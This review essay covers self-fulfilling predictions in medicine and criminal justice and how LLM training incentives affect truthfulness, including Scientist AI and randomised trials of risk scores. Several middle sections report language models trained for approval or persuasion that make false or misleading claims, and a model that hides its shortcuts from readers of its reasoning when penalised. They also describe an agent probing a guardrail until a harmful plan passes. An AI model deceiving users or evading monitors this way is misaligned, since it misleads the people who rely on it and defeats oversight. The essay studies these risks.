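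### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning often looks wrong afterwards because people acted on it and prevented the harm. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which prompts the authorities to stop it.

A medical model can seem inaccurate because doctors acted on its predictions. Suppose that, without treatment, 40% of one group of patients and 10% of another, equally large group will have a heart attack. A model identifies the first group, doctors give those patients a preventive drug, and that group's rate falls to 12%. The drug prevents 28 heart attacks per hundred patients treated, but the model now seems to overestimate their risk more than threefold, and its AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.53. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw the model.

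Retraining is no better if doctors treat only patients whose forecast risk is above 20%. The retrained model will forecast 12%, so the doctors will stop treating, and the rate will return to 40%. The next model will forecast 40%, and the cycle will start again. No single forecast is right, because any forecast above 20% leads to treatment and a rate of 12%, while any other forecast leads to a rate of 40%.

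Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, showed that accurate public forecasts can still exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can also find them efficiently, even if people's responses jump suddenly, by choosing at random among slightly different forecasts. For the heart patients, the forecaster could forecast just above 20% for about 71% of the group and just below 20% for the rest. The 71% would then get the drug, and the overall rate would be 20%, as forecast. But the other 29% would go without a drug that works so that the forecast could be accurate.

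Perdomo does not recommend this. He proves that such forecasts can have the largest possible squared error, even though they are calibrated. For example, a bank might be certain to fail if the published probability of failure is above one half, certain to survive if it is below, and equally likely to do either if it is exactly one half. A forecast of one half is calibrated, but any other forecast would have a smaller squared error. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would both be perfectly accurate, but the bank would survive if the forecast were 0 and fail if it were 1.

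A model can score poorly because its warnings worked, but this doesn't explain every poor result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility changes how to interpret studies such as the external test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. According to Liu and colleagues, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all patients. If alerts led doctors to prevent sepsis, those patients would drop out of the count and the share missed would rise. But if the model had flagged 80% of the patients heading for sepsis, doctors would have had to prevent almost nine in ten of the flagged cases for the share missed to reach 67%. Poor prediction is a likelier explanation for most of the shortfall.

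High accuracy can be a bad sign when a prediction is meant to help prevent the outcome it predicts. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that warnings about school dropouts in Wisconsin were highly accurate but had no effect, whereas a working system should make its predictions less accurate by helping the students it flags stay in school.

### Forecasts learned under an old policy

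A model can also mislead before anyone acts on it, because its training records reflect earlier decisions. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss a well-known case from Pittsburgh, where a model of pneumonia deaths gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. These patients did well because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. If the hospital had begun to admit only patients with a high predicted risk, it would have sent the asthma patients home, and the forecasts, which were accurate under the old policy, would have been badly wrong.

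Koepke and Robinson's "zombie predictions" overestimate risk because they ignore recent reforms. Suppose 30% of one group of defendants used to miss their court dates, until the court began sending text reminders that cut the figure to 15%. A model trained on the older records will still forecast 30%, so judges who detain everyone above 20% will detain these defendants even though their actual risk is now below the cutoff. The mistake is hard to discover because people in jail cannot show that they would have come to court.

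Past decisions can create a risk factor. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, imagine judges who wrongly believe that men are more likely to reoffend than women and therefore imprison more of them. Suppose 20% of both men and women reoffend if they are not imprisoned and 40% if they are. If judges imprison 60% of men and 30% of women, 32% of men and 26% of women will reoffend. A developer who trains a model on these records will correctly find that being male now predicts reoffending. Judges who rely on the model may then imprison more men and widen the gap.

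Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer this as proof that the mechanism is possible. They do not identify a real defendant whose risk score caused a later crime, but they give reasons to take each step seriously. Several studies that compared similar defendants found that those who had been in prison reoffended more, although the defendants may have differed in ways the records omit. American courts also use risk scores in sentencing. A Wisconsin court cited Eric Loomis's COMPAS score among its reasons for ruling out probation, and later stated that it would have passed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should have asked whether it would have passed the same sentence if the score had been different.

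### Remedies and their limits

Developers can build a model that predicts the outcome under each possible action. For the second group in the invented case, the model would predict 60% survival with treatment and 30% without. Doctors who saw both numbers would have a clear reason to treat, and their decision would not make either prediction false.

Zezulka and Genin argue that this also removes an ambiguity. Saying that a jobseeker is at high risk of long-term unemployment can mean that it will happen unless someone helps, or that it will happen regardless. A caseworker who reads it the second way may give the training place to somebody else. Zezulka and Genin found in Swiss records that high-risk jobseekers had been less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to benefit most.

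They prefer this remedy to choosing whatever forecast has the best effects, such as the false 75% that would get the second group treated. Caseworkers may start to discount forecasts if they suspect that someone has adjusted them to influence decisions, and people who disagree about whom to help cannot settle the matter with forecasts that already favour one side. The usual advice to weigh the consequences of errors does not help either, because it addresses Rudner and Douglas's worry about scientists being wrong, and a self-fulfilling forecast causes harm by coming true.

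The missing number is hard to learn because, like any treatment effect, it requires a randomised trial or strong assumptions about the records. The invented hospital treated everyone, so no algorithm could estimate the 30% from its records. Even good forecasts for each action can become false if people react to the forecasts, such as when a patient loses hope after reading one.

A hospital can test a model's effect by randomly choosing which doctors have access to it and comparing patient outcomes between the two groups of doctors. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a trial the best evidence that deployment is safe. The trial requires many patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. If 20 doctors treat 50 patients each and 5% of the variation in outcomes is between doctors, the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.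 The result also depends on how doctors used the model during the trial, which may change as they come to trust it more or less.

Where a trial is impossible, hospitals can monitor treatments and outcomes as well as accuracy. In the invented case, counting the deaths in each group would have revealed the harm that AUROC did not show. But comparing outcomes before and after deployment cannot separate the model's effect from that of a new drug or a harsh winter. Recording every forecast helps. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) showed that, under certain conditions, ordinary machine learning can estimate how forecasts change outcomes, but only if the collected data include the forecasts.

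Regulators have not yet made this routine. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that the American and European medicines agencies both recommend monitoring after deployment, but that their guidance centres on predictive performance. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, add that researchers in the ethics of algorithms have studied bias extensively but have paid very little attention to predictions that shape what they predict. They argue that such predictions create new responsibilities for developers, users, regulators and policymakers. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen had earlier proposed that developers of criminal risk scores should predict only behaviour that does not depend on the prediction, and should answer for the harm if they fail. A court could not apply that standard to COMPAS without knowing how each defendant would have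 behaved under a different sentence.

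## What happens to truth when language models are rewarded for results

The hospital models in the last section changed what happened to patients, but nobody had trained them to do so. Developers of language models, by contrast, train their models to produce more of the answers that people like or that get a task done. A false answer that works as well as a true one gets the same reward.

### What each stage of training rewards

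Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate an enormous quantity of human writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the model step by step so that behaviour they judge good becomes more likely. Bengio distinguishes between reinforcement learning for reasoning, for acting and for approval. The table adds how each form of training could favour a falsehood.

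| Training | What scores well | When a falsehood can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Giving a high probability to what people wrote | People often write it |
| Reasoning | Reaching an answer that passes a check | The check misses the error |
| Acting | Completing a task, for example with software tools | It helps to complete the task |
| Approval | Pleasing human raters, or a model that predicts their ratings | The raters like it and do not notice |

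Training on results can make a model more accurate. Reasoning training rewards correct answers, so for a mathematics problem with a reliable check, optimising outcomes is the same as seeking the truth. Bengio describes how models trained this way learn to write out a private chain of thought, which helps them get the right answer. The two aims differ when whoever gives the reward cannot tell a true answer from a false one, or does not care whether the answer is true.

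### Probable text and true statements

In pretraining, a language model forecasts only which word comes next. This resembles truth-seeking because the usual penalty, the logarithmic score, is a proper score, but a perfect score would show only that the model can predict what people write. What people write is a proxy for what is true, much as hospital admission was a proxy for harm.

Lopez-Paz (2026) argues in *Against All Likelihood* that likelihood is neither sufficient nor necessary for truth. If a model's training text repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model will give that answer, and it will be correct by the standard of likelihood. A statement can also be unlikely and true, because unlikely things happen every day, such as someone winning the lottery or learning that they have a rare disease.

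The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. A model that gives a ticket a one-in-a-million chance of winning has made no mistake, even if the ticket wins. It goes wrong only if it treats the most probable continuation as a fact and states that the ticket lost. The Berlin example is more serious, because no amount of extra text of the same kind would correct the error.

Lopez-Paz proposes judging a claim by whether it holds across different settings. People believe that Paris is the capital of France because newspapers, encyclopaedias and teachers all agree, and a thousand more copies of one newspaper would add no evidence. Somebody still has to decide which settings to compare, and Lopez-Paz accepts that there is no general recipe for this. There is limited evidence that invariant risk minimisation, a method that trains models to rely on relationships that are stable across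 settings, does better than ordinary training.

One of the paper's examples suggests why. A quantity Y equals X₁ plus noise with variance e², and a later measurement X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. When e is 1, the most accurate linear forecast of Y is half of X₁ plus half of X₂. The best weights change with e, whereas the forecast "Y equals X₁" reflects how Y arises and stays the same whatever the value of e. If e rises to 3, a forecaster who keeps the half-and-half rule does much better than one who uses "Y equals X₁", with an average squared error of 2.5 compared with 9. If e falls to 0.1, the half-and-half rule does much worse, with an error of 0.25 compared with 0.01.

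### Grading that rewards guessing

Language models often state invented facts with confidence, a fault that researchers call hallucination. Lopez-Paz cites Kalai and colleagues, who trace it partly to training and tests that reward confident guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right scores 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. If a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it will score 60 by answering "I don't know" to the other 40. If it guesses instead, it will average 70 points and 30 false answers.

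If each wrong answer instead loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), which is above zero only if p exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 1, guessing raises the expected score only when p is above one half, and the score of the model that always guesses drops to 40. With c = 3, p must be above three quarters. The clinic's treatment threshold has the same form, and the right value of c likewise depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the person who relies on it.

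Scoring the model's probabilities with a proper score would avoid having to choose c, but readers see sentences, not probabilities. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, gives the example of a model that is 70% confident about each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", it will still mislead a trusting reader 15 times without warning. The grading therefore has to cover the wording as well.

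DeVilling argues that training models for approval makes the wording worse, because raters prefer full, polished answers and mark down those that admit doubt. But raters can check some facts and will penalise errors they notice, so DeVilling goes too far in treating truth as unrewarded. Experiments are needed to measure how much truth suffers.

### Training for approval

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced with indifference to truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training language models to win approval produces this indifference.

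They used a simulated shop in which an AI assistant advises a customer who can see only the prices. In each of 1,200 scenarios they took the cheapest of three products and varied whether the assistant's information showed that it had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or left the feature out. They then compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction, using another language model to classify what the assistant claimed. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

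| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant's positive claims gave the customer almost no information. If the three situations are equally common, the assistant's information supported 73% of its positive claims before training and only 39% afterwards. If the assistant had ignored its information, the figure would have been 33%.

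The training might have damaged what the model knew, or only what it said. To separate the two, Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then measured indifference with a Bullshit Index,

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the belief that a statement is true and the yes-or-no claim that it is. Suppose a model has a belief of 0.9 about half the features and 0.1 about the rest. If it claims only the features in the first half, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims 90% of the first half and 80% of the second, r is 0.14 and the index is 0.86. A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would also score 0, because a consistent liar is not indifferent, so the researchers checked the sign of r as well.

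The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it. This conclusion depends on how well the model's multiple-choice answers capture whatever drives its replies in conversation, which is hard to establish.

More than 80% of the trained assistant's answers received the top rating, so the training achieved its goal of high ratings. But paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, became more common and more harmful to customers. Its estimated effect on the value of their decisions went from −0.49 to −0.89 on the study's scale.

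Someone who favours judging a model by its results can reply that the developers rewarded the wrong result, because the ratings measured first impressions. If customers had rated the advice after the product arrived, a false claim about the product would have lost much of its advantage. This is a good reply for a shop, where buyers soon find out whether a claim was true, but it helps less with medical or financial advice, because recipients may never learn what better advice would have achieved.

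These were small models in one artificial market. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, Liang and colleagues found that approval training increased paltering, empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims by only about 8% to 10% each. The human judges in their checks hardly agreed on which answers had these faults. The figures on product features are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the facts in that test.

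A conflict of interest can have a similar effect without further training. When the researchers told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1% in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking models to reason before answering consistently led to more empty rhetoric and paltering.

### Training to win customers, voters and readers

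Companies and campaigns have their own reasons to train models on results. For *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In a method they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

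They tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A model just as good as its untrained version would win 50% of contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
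| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. The models made these false claims despite explicit instructions to stay truthful.

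The trade-off between performance and truthfulness looks less consistent in the paper's table than in its summary. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand. If each percentage comes from 1,024 independent messages, chance could easily account for the changes in sales and elections. Qwen's increase on social media is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

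The direction of the changes is more persuasive than the size of most of them. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more readers while spreading less disinformation, so competing for an audience does not always make a model less truthful. Losing accuracy also did not always help a model compete, since Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won almost no extra customers.

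Results from a simulated audience may not hold for a real one. Voters hear from other candidates and have memories of their own, and customers can return a case that turns out not to be silicone. El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated figure. They did not test the election or social media results this way, and the sales test does not show whether the false claims caused the preference.

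### Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts

When developers try to discourage bad behaviour by penalising what a model writes, they may change only the writing. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 30 tasks out of 100, such as copying an expected answer instead of working it out, and mentions this in its written reasoning in 20 of them. If developers penalise reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer. If it still takes 30 but mentions only five, unmentioned shortcuts rise from 10 to 25, and anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would think its behaviour had improved.

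### A predictor with no stake in the results

One response to this evidence is to stop rewarding models for their effects altogether. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose Scientist AI, a three-stage system that would estimate how probable statements are without aiming to influence what happens as a result. They first set out the safety argument in June 2026 and revised it in July.

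The first stage rewrites the training data so that the model does not confuse what people say with what is true. Direct measurements, the output of computations and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim, with its source and date. For example, a web page asserting that the flat Earth accelerates upwards is rewritten as the true statement that the Flat Earth Society claimed this in 2025. The model then has to assign a separate probability to the claim being true.

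Suppose three newspapers report that a bridge has collapsed, an event that had a probability of 1% before the reports. Each paper had a 90% chance of reporting a collapse if it had happened and a 1% chance if it had not. If the papers investigated independently, the probability of a collapse rises to 99.99%. If all three copied one agency's story, it rises only to 48%. A model trained to imitate text is trained on the same sentence three times in either case, but a model that tracks sources can distinguish the two.

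In the second stage, a predictor learns to approximate the probability that Bayes' theorem, applied to broad initial assumptions and the rewritten data, would give for any statement. It can answer directly or use a component called the Explainer, which generates intermediate statements such as the steps of a proof. The predictor evaluates each one, and the system averages the results.

The third stage is ordinary code that selects what to release. It includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm compared with withholding it. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. For example, raising the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002 increases the log-odds by about 0.69. The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is often untrue in medicine.

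Training has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the downstream effects of the predictor's answers play no part in selecting it. The developers fix the data before training starts. They may not reward the predictor for the effects of its answers or choose between versions of it by how each performs in the world. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If the developers later observe such consequences, they can add them to the data for a new training run.

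An accurate predictor can steer events, as Bengio and colleagues show with a simple example. A marker moves up or down one step at a time, and the chance of a step up equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct. A predictor that gave 3/4 whenever the marker was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above 5 would be perfectly calibrated, and would also push the marker towards 5.

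Bengio and colleagues exclude this by requiring symmetry. Nothing in the predictor's data distinguishes up from down, so swapping the two directions should swap its forecasts. Any pull towards 5 must then come with an equal pull towards −5. The requirement does not exclude a pull towards 0, because swapping the directions leaves 0 unchanged. It is also too strict for a real predictor, which makes lopsided errors, so the researchers apply it to the training process instead.

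### The safety argument

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even through the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount compared with releasing nothing. They prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

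The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most C times its starting value, and so at most C × R. The overall probability is an average over the groups, so it cannot exceed C × R either. The result is therefore only as useful as the reasons for thinking that C and R are small, and nobody can compute either in practice.

The case for a small R is that serious harm would need many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot could seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each only if the predictor misjudged 10,000 replies. If each misjudgement had a probability of 1% and they were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The case for a small C is that training rewards predictors only for explaining the data well, so nothing directs training towards the rare dangerous ones.

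The first of these arguments relies on independence, which is its weak point. A single misconception, such as the belief that flattery is harmless, could make a predictor misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors in some group had that misconception, the dangerous share would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues describe their figure as illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the example gives little reason to expect R to be tiny.

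The theorem also defines danger by the ideal Bayesian probabilities rather than by what would actually happen, so a predictor that overlooks a hazard the data do not reveal does not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues further assume that the ideal predictor would itself be safe behind the guardrail. Checking each answer does not guarantee this, because small risks can accumulate. If each of a hundred answers added 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, together they would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

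Researchers could test part of the argument by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

### Answers that change the world

A forecast can be self-fulfilling even if nobody trained the forecaster to steer outcomes. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor would treat the release of its own answer as an event with consequences. The third stage looks for an answer q that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing q. There may be several such answers. In the earlier example of a bank that fails only if people expect it to, forecasts of 0 and 1 would both come true, and the code would choose between them by an explicit rule, such as picking the one that leads to less harm. If no answer is consistent with its own effects, the code can release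 the one that comes closest.

This reply moves the choice between outcomes out of the trained model and into code that people can read and argue about, much as Lindley wanted to bring in utilities only after the probabilities. That is better than leaving the choice unnoticed inside the model, but whoever writes the rule must still decide which outcomes to prefer.

### A predictor inside an agent

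Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor and a program that acts on its answers together form an agent. Their guarantee covers only the predictor, not misuse, hostile queries, agents built on top of the predictor or groups of predictors that interact. They intend the predictor to check an agent's proposed actions.

An agent that keeps searching could eventually get a harmful plan past such a check. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, and its errors are independent. An agent that submitted 500 different harmful plans would have about a 99% chance of getting at least one approved. A guardrail that is accurate on average may therefore be inadequate against an agent that benefits from the guardrail's mistakes.

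Developers could also bring back selection by results without breaking the rules of any single training run. If a company drops a predictor that customers dislike and keeps one they like, it has selected that predictor for its effects on people.

### True answers and honest answers

The hardest objection concerns whether training can produce honesty at all. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. Suppose a weather station's wind gauge jams at zero on a windy day. If a system has no sign of the fault and reports no wind, its answer is honest but not truthful. If it has detected the fault and still reports no wind because its graders rely on the same gauge, it is being dishonest.

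They prove that for a capable enough system with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding true answers would therefore reward honesty in such a system, but people can reward only what they can check.

Suppose an engineer labels easy pieces of code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes. One model learns to label code by whether it is correct, and another learns to label it as the engineer would. Both get perfect scores in training. When new code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first model labels it faulty and the second labels it correct.

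Friedl and colleagues prove two general results. If the graders make mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs as well as possible in all circumstances will copy the graders, including their mistakes. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either a model that copies the graders or one that doesn't, as long as the training process doesn't favour some models over others that perform equally well. This proves that the bad result is possible but doesn't establish how probable it is. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to Scientist AI. Ward is an author of both papers.

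Bengio and colleagues partly address this with a predictor that does not learn from a grader's verdicts. Its training data distinguish "the engineer called this code correct" from "this code is correct", and people would ask it only about the second kind of statement. In principle, training also favours the Bayesian probabilities for every statement, because they are the objective's single best solution. People could inspect the Explainer's intermediate statements.

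Whether this escapes the theorem depends on how the predictor treats statements that nobody has checked, and the data cannot directly show how it should treat them. Bengio and colleagues expect it to settle on the plain meaning, because one fact can explain what many people say in many places and is simpler than a separate rule for each speaker. They call this an assumption that needs testing. Where most speakers share the same mistake, "what people would say" might be just as simple. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem, but argue that their safety theorem does not need a full solution, because a dishonest predictor would be dangerous only if its errors were coordinated. The argument therefore depends again on whether R is small.

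### Whether anyone would use it

A system that often answers "I don't know" may lose customers to one that guesses. Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor need not be less knowledgeable than an ordinary language model, because the rewritten data contain everything in the original text plus the sources. In principle, ordinary next-word predictions could be recovered from it. Bengio and colleagues call this an engineering requirement that they have not verified, and it does not address whether customers would choose such a system. In El and Zou's test on people, the model trained on customers' choices beat the one that was not, 56% to 44%. A hospital or regulator might pay for accuracy anyway, but a seller of phone cases has less reason to.

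This may be why the project now concentrates on checking other systems. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and the AI institute Mila is building an honest system as a guardrail. The 2026 paper specifies what the first stage must achieve but provides no finished algorithm for it. Its design also rules out starting from an existing language model, because such a model would already have learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest a more modest experiment that would retrain an existing model on the rewritten data with the new objective and compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models.

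## What trials of deployed decision systems have found

Scientist AI is still a proposal, but courts, colleges and hospitals have used simpler predictors for years, and researchers have tested some of them on real decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of risk scores in criminal justice, separates three questions about such a tool: whether it predicts what happens, whether it does so better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool can predict well, and better than judges, without improving their decisions, for instance because they ignore it.

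To answer the third question, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without the tool, ideally by choosing at random which cases get it.

### Risk scores shown to judges

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives two ratings from 1 to 6, one for the risk that a person released before trial will miss court and one for the risk that they will commit a new crime. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and separately flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation about bail.

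Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the court the PSA only if the number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people with a new-crime rating of 5, the court released 45% without payment when it had the PSA and 58% when it did not. The share of people who committed a new crime did not change significantly; it was 28% in the PSA group and 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

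Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high ratings for missing court missed it only slightly more often than others. The other is that bail made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released without payment but not if given bail. If such people are equally common at every rating, setting bail for 13 more people in every hundred would prevent misbehaviour by fewer than one of them (0.05 × 13 = 0.65). A trial would need tens of thousands of cases to detect an effect that small. The Dane County result is therefore good evidence against a large effect on crime, but not against a small one.

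A second trial, in four Utah counties, had a clearer effect on decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 cases in which judges set bail from written files, without a hearing. The paper's counts imply that judges released 18% of people without bail when they did not have the PSA and 24% when they did. About 16% of the first group and 17% of the second were arrested again within two years, a difference of roughly one standard error. The PSA led Utah's judges to demand bail from fewer people, with no clear increase in rearrests. Anyone who regards unnecessary bail as a harm would count that as a benefit, although some people stay in jail for other reasons even when a judge does not require bail.

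The PSA may have had more effect in Utah than in Dane County because Utah judges were much stricter than its recommendations. The Dane County court was more lenient than the recommendations, and its overall rate of release without payment hardly changed. Across the studies it covers, *Man and machine* finds "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Advisers and at-risk students

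Predictions may do more good when they lead to help rather than detention. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* evaluates a programme at 11 American universities for students who came from low-income families or whose parents had not been to university. Software alerted advisers to students at academic risk, and the advisers contacted those students and helped them plan their degrees. Most advisers had no more than 150 students each, far fewer than usual. Ithaka S+R, the trial's independent evaluator, randomly assigned about half of the students to the programme, and the rest received ordinary advice.

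At Georgia State University, 68% of students in the programme graduated within six years, compared with 61% of those outside it. Among the 10,037 students analysed across all 11 universities, the rate was 70% in both groups. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of the 11 universities would show a difference as statistically clear as Georgia State's. But a real effect there is plausible, because Georgia State ran the programme for six years and the others stopped after three. Nearly all of Georgia State's gain was among Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% in the programme and 55% outside it.

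The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the predictions, because students in the programme also got more time with an adviser. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) used records of 5,269 meetings at Georgia State to test whether advisers' choice of action was related to how students later fared, among students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. Five kinds of action passed this test, and the researchers estimate from this that two in three of the advisers' actions were plausibly guided by expertise the algorithm lacked. Advisers' notes mention money problems and personal circumstances, for example. Passing the test does not prove that an action helped, since the adviser may only have noticed that a student was already in trouble.

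Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System shows how little an accurate warning may achieve by itself. It predicts which pupils are at risk of not graduating and leaves schools to decide what to do. No trial randomised the warnings, so researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just above the cutoff for a warning with those just below it. These pupils are nearly identical apart from the warning, so the comparison is almost as good as a randomised one, but only for pupils near the cutoff. Liu and colleagues describe the effects as weak or null. Schechtman and colleagues add that the researchers lacked data on what schools did after a warning, so nobody can tell whether staff ignored the warnings or gave help that did not work.

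### Outreach to people who have been in jail

A trial in Johnson County, Kansas, did record what happened after the predictions. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built to predict which people released from jail in the previous three years would return within a year. The outreach was for those with a history of mental health needs. A mental health team had time to contact 100 people a month, at first by phone and then in person.

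The county did not know whether to start with the people at highest risk, who might need more than a phone call. The researchers therefore chose people at high, middle and low predicted risk and compared each group with similar people they had randomly assigned to receive no extra outreach. The outreach team did not know anyone's risk level. The table gives the results for the roughly 500 people in the highest group.

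| Outcome over the following year | Without outreach | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Arrested in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Returned to jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | 6.8 |

The model predicted well, and the outreach clearly led more people to use mental health services. The other outcomes all changed in the hoped-for direction, but each change was less than twice its standard error. The pandemic also began during the follow-up year, when jail bookings fell by about 40% and the team started sending letters instead of visiting.

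Effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent in the two lower-risk groups. Targeting by risk therefore seems to have suited this programme, but it would have worked badly for the financial aid reminders. A targeting rule that works for one kind of help may not work for another.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a good test for prediction because doctors know that early antibiotics help. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised trials of sepsis alerts, each in one hospital. In the first, which had 598 patients, the alert also notified a pharmacist automatically. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. In the second, in Thailand, the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1%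 to 68.4%, although the median wait fell by only four minutes. The first trial is better evidence that an alert can help patients as well as speed up their care, but it tested the alert and the pharmacist notification together.

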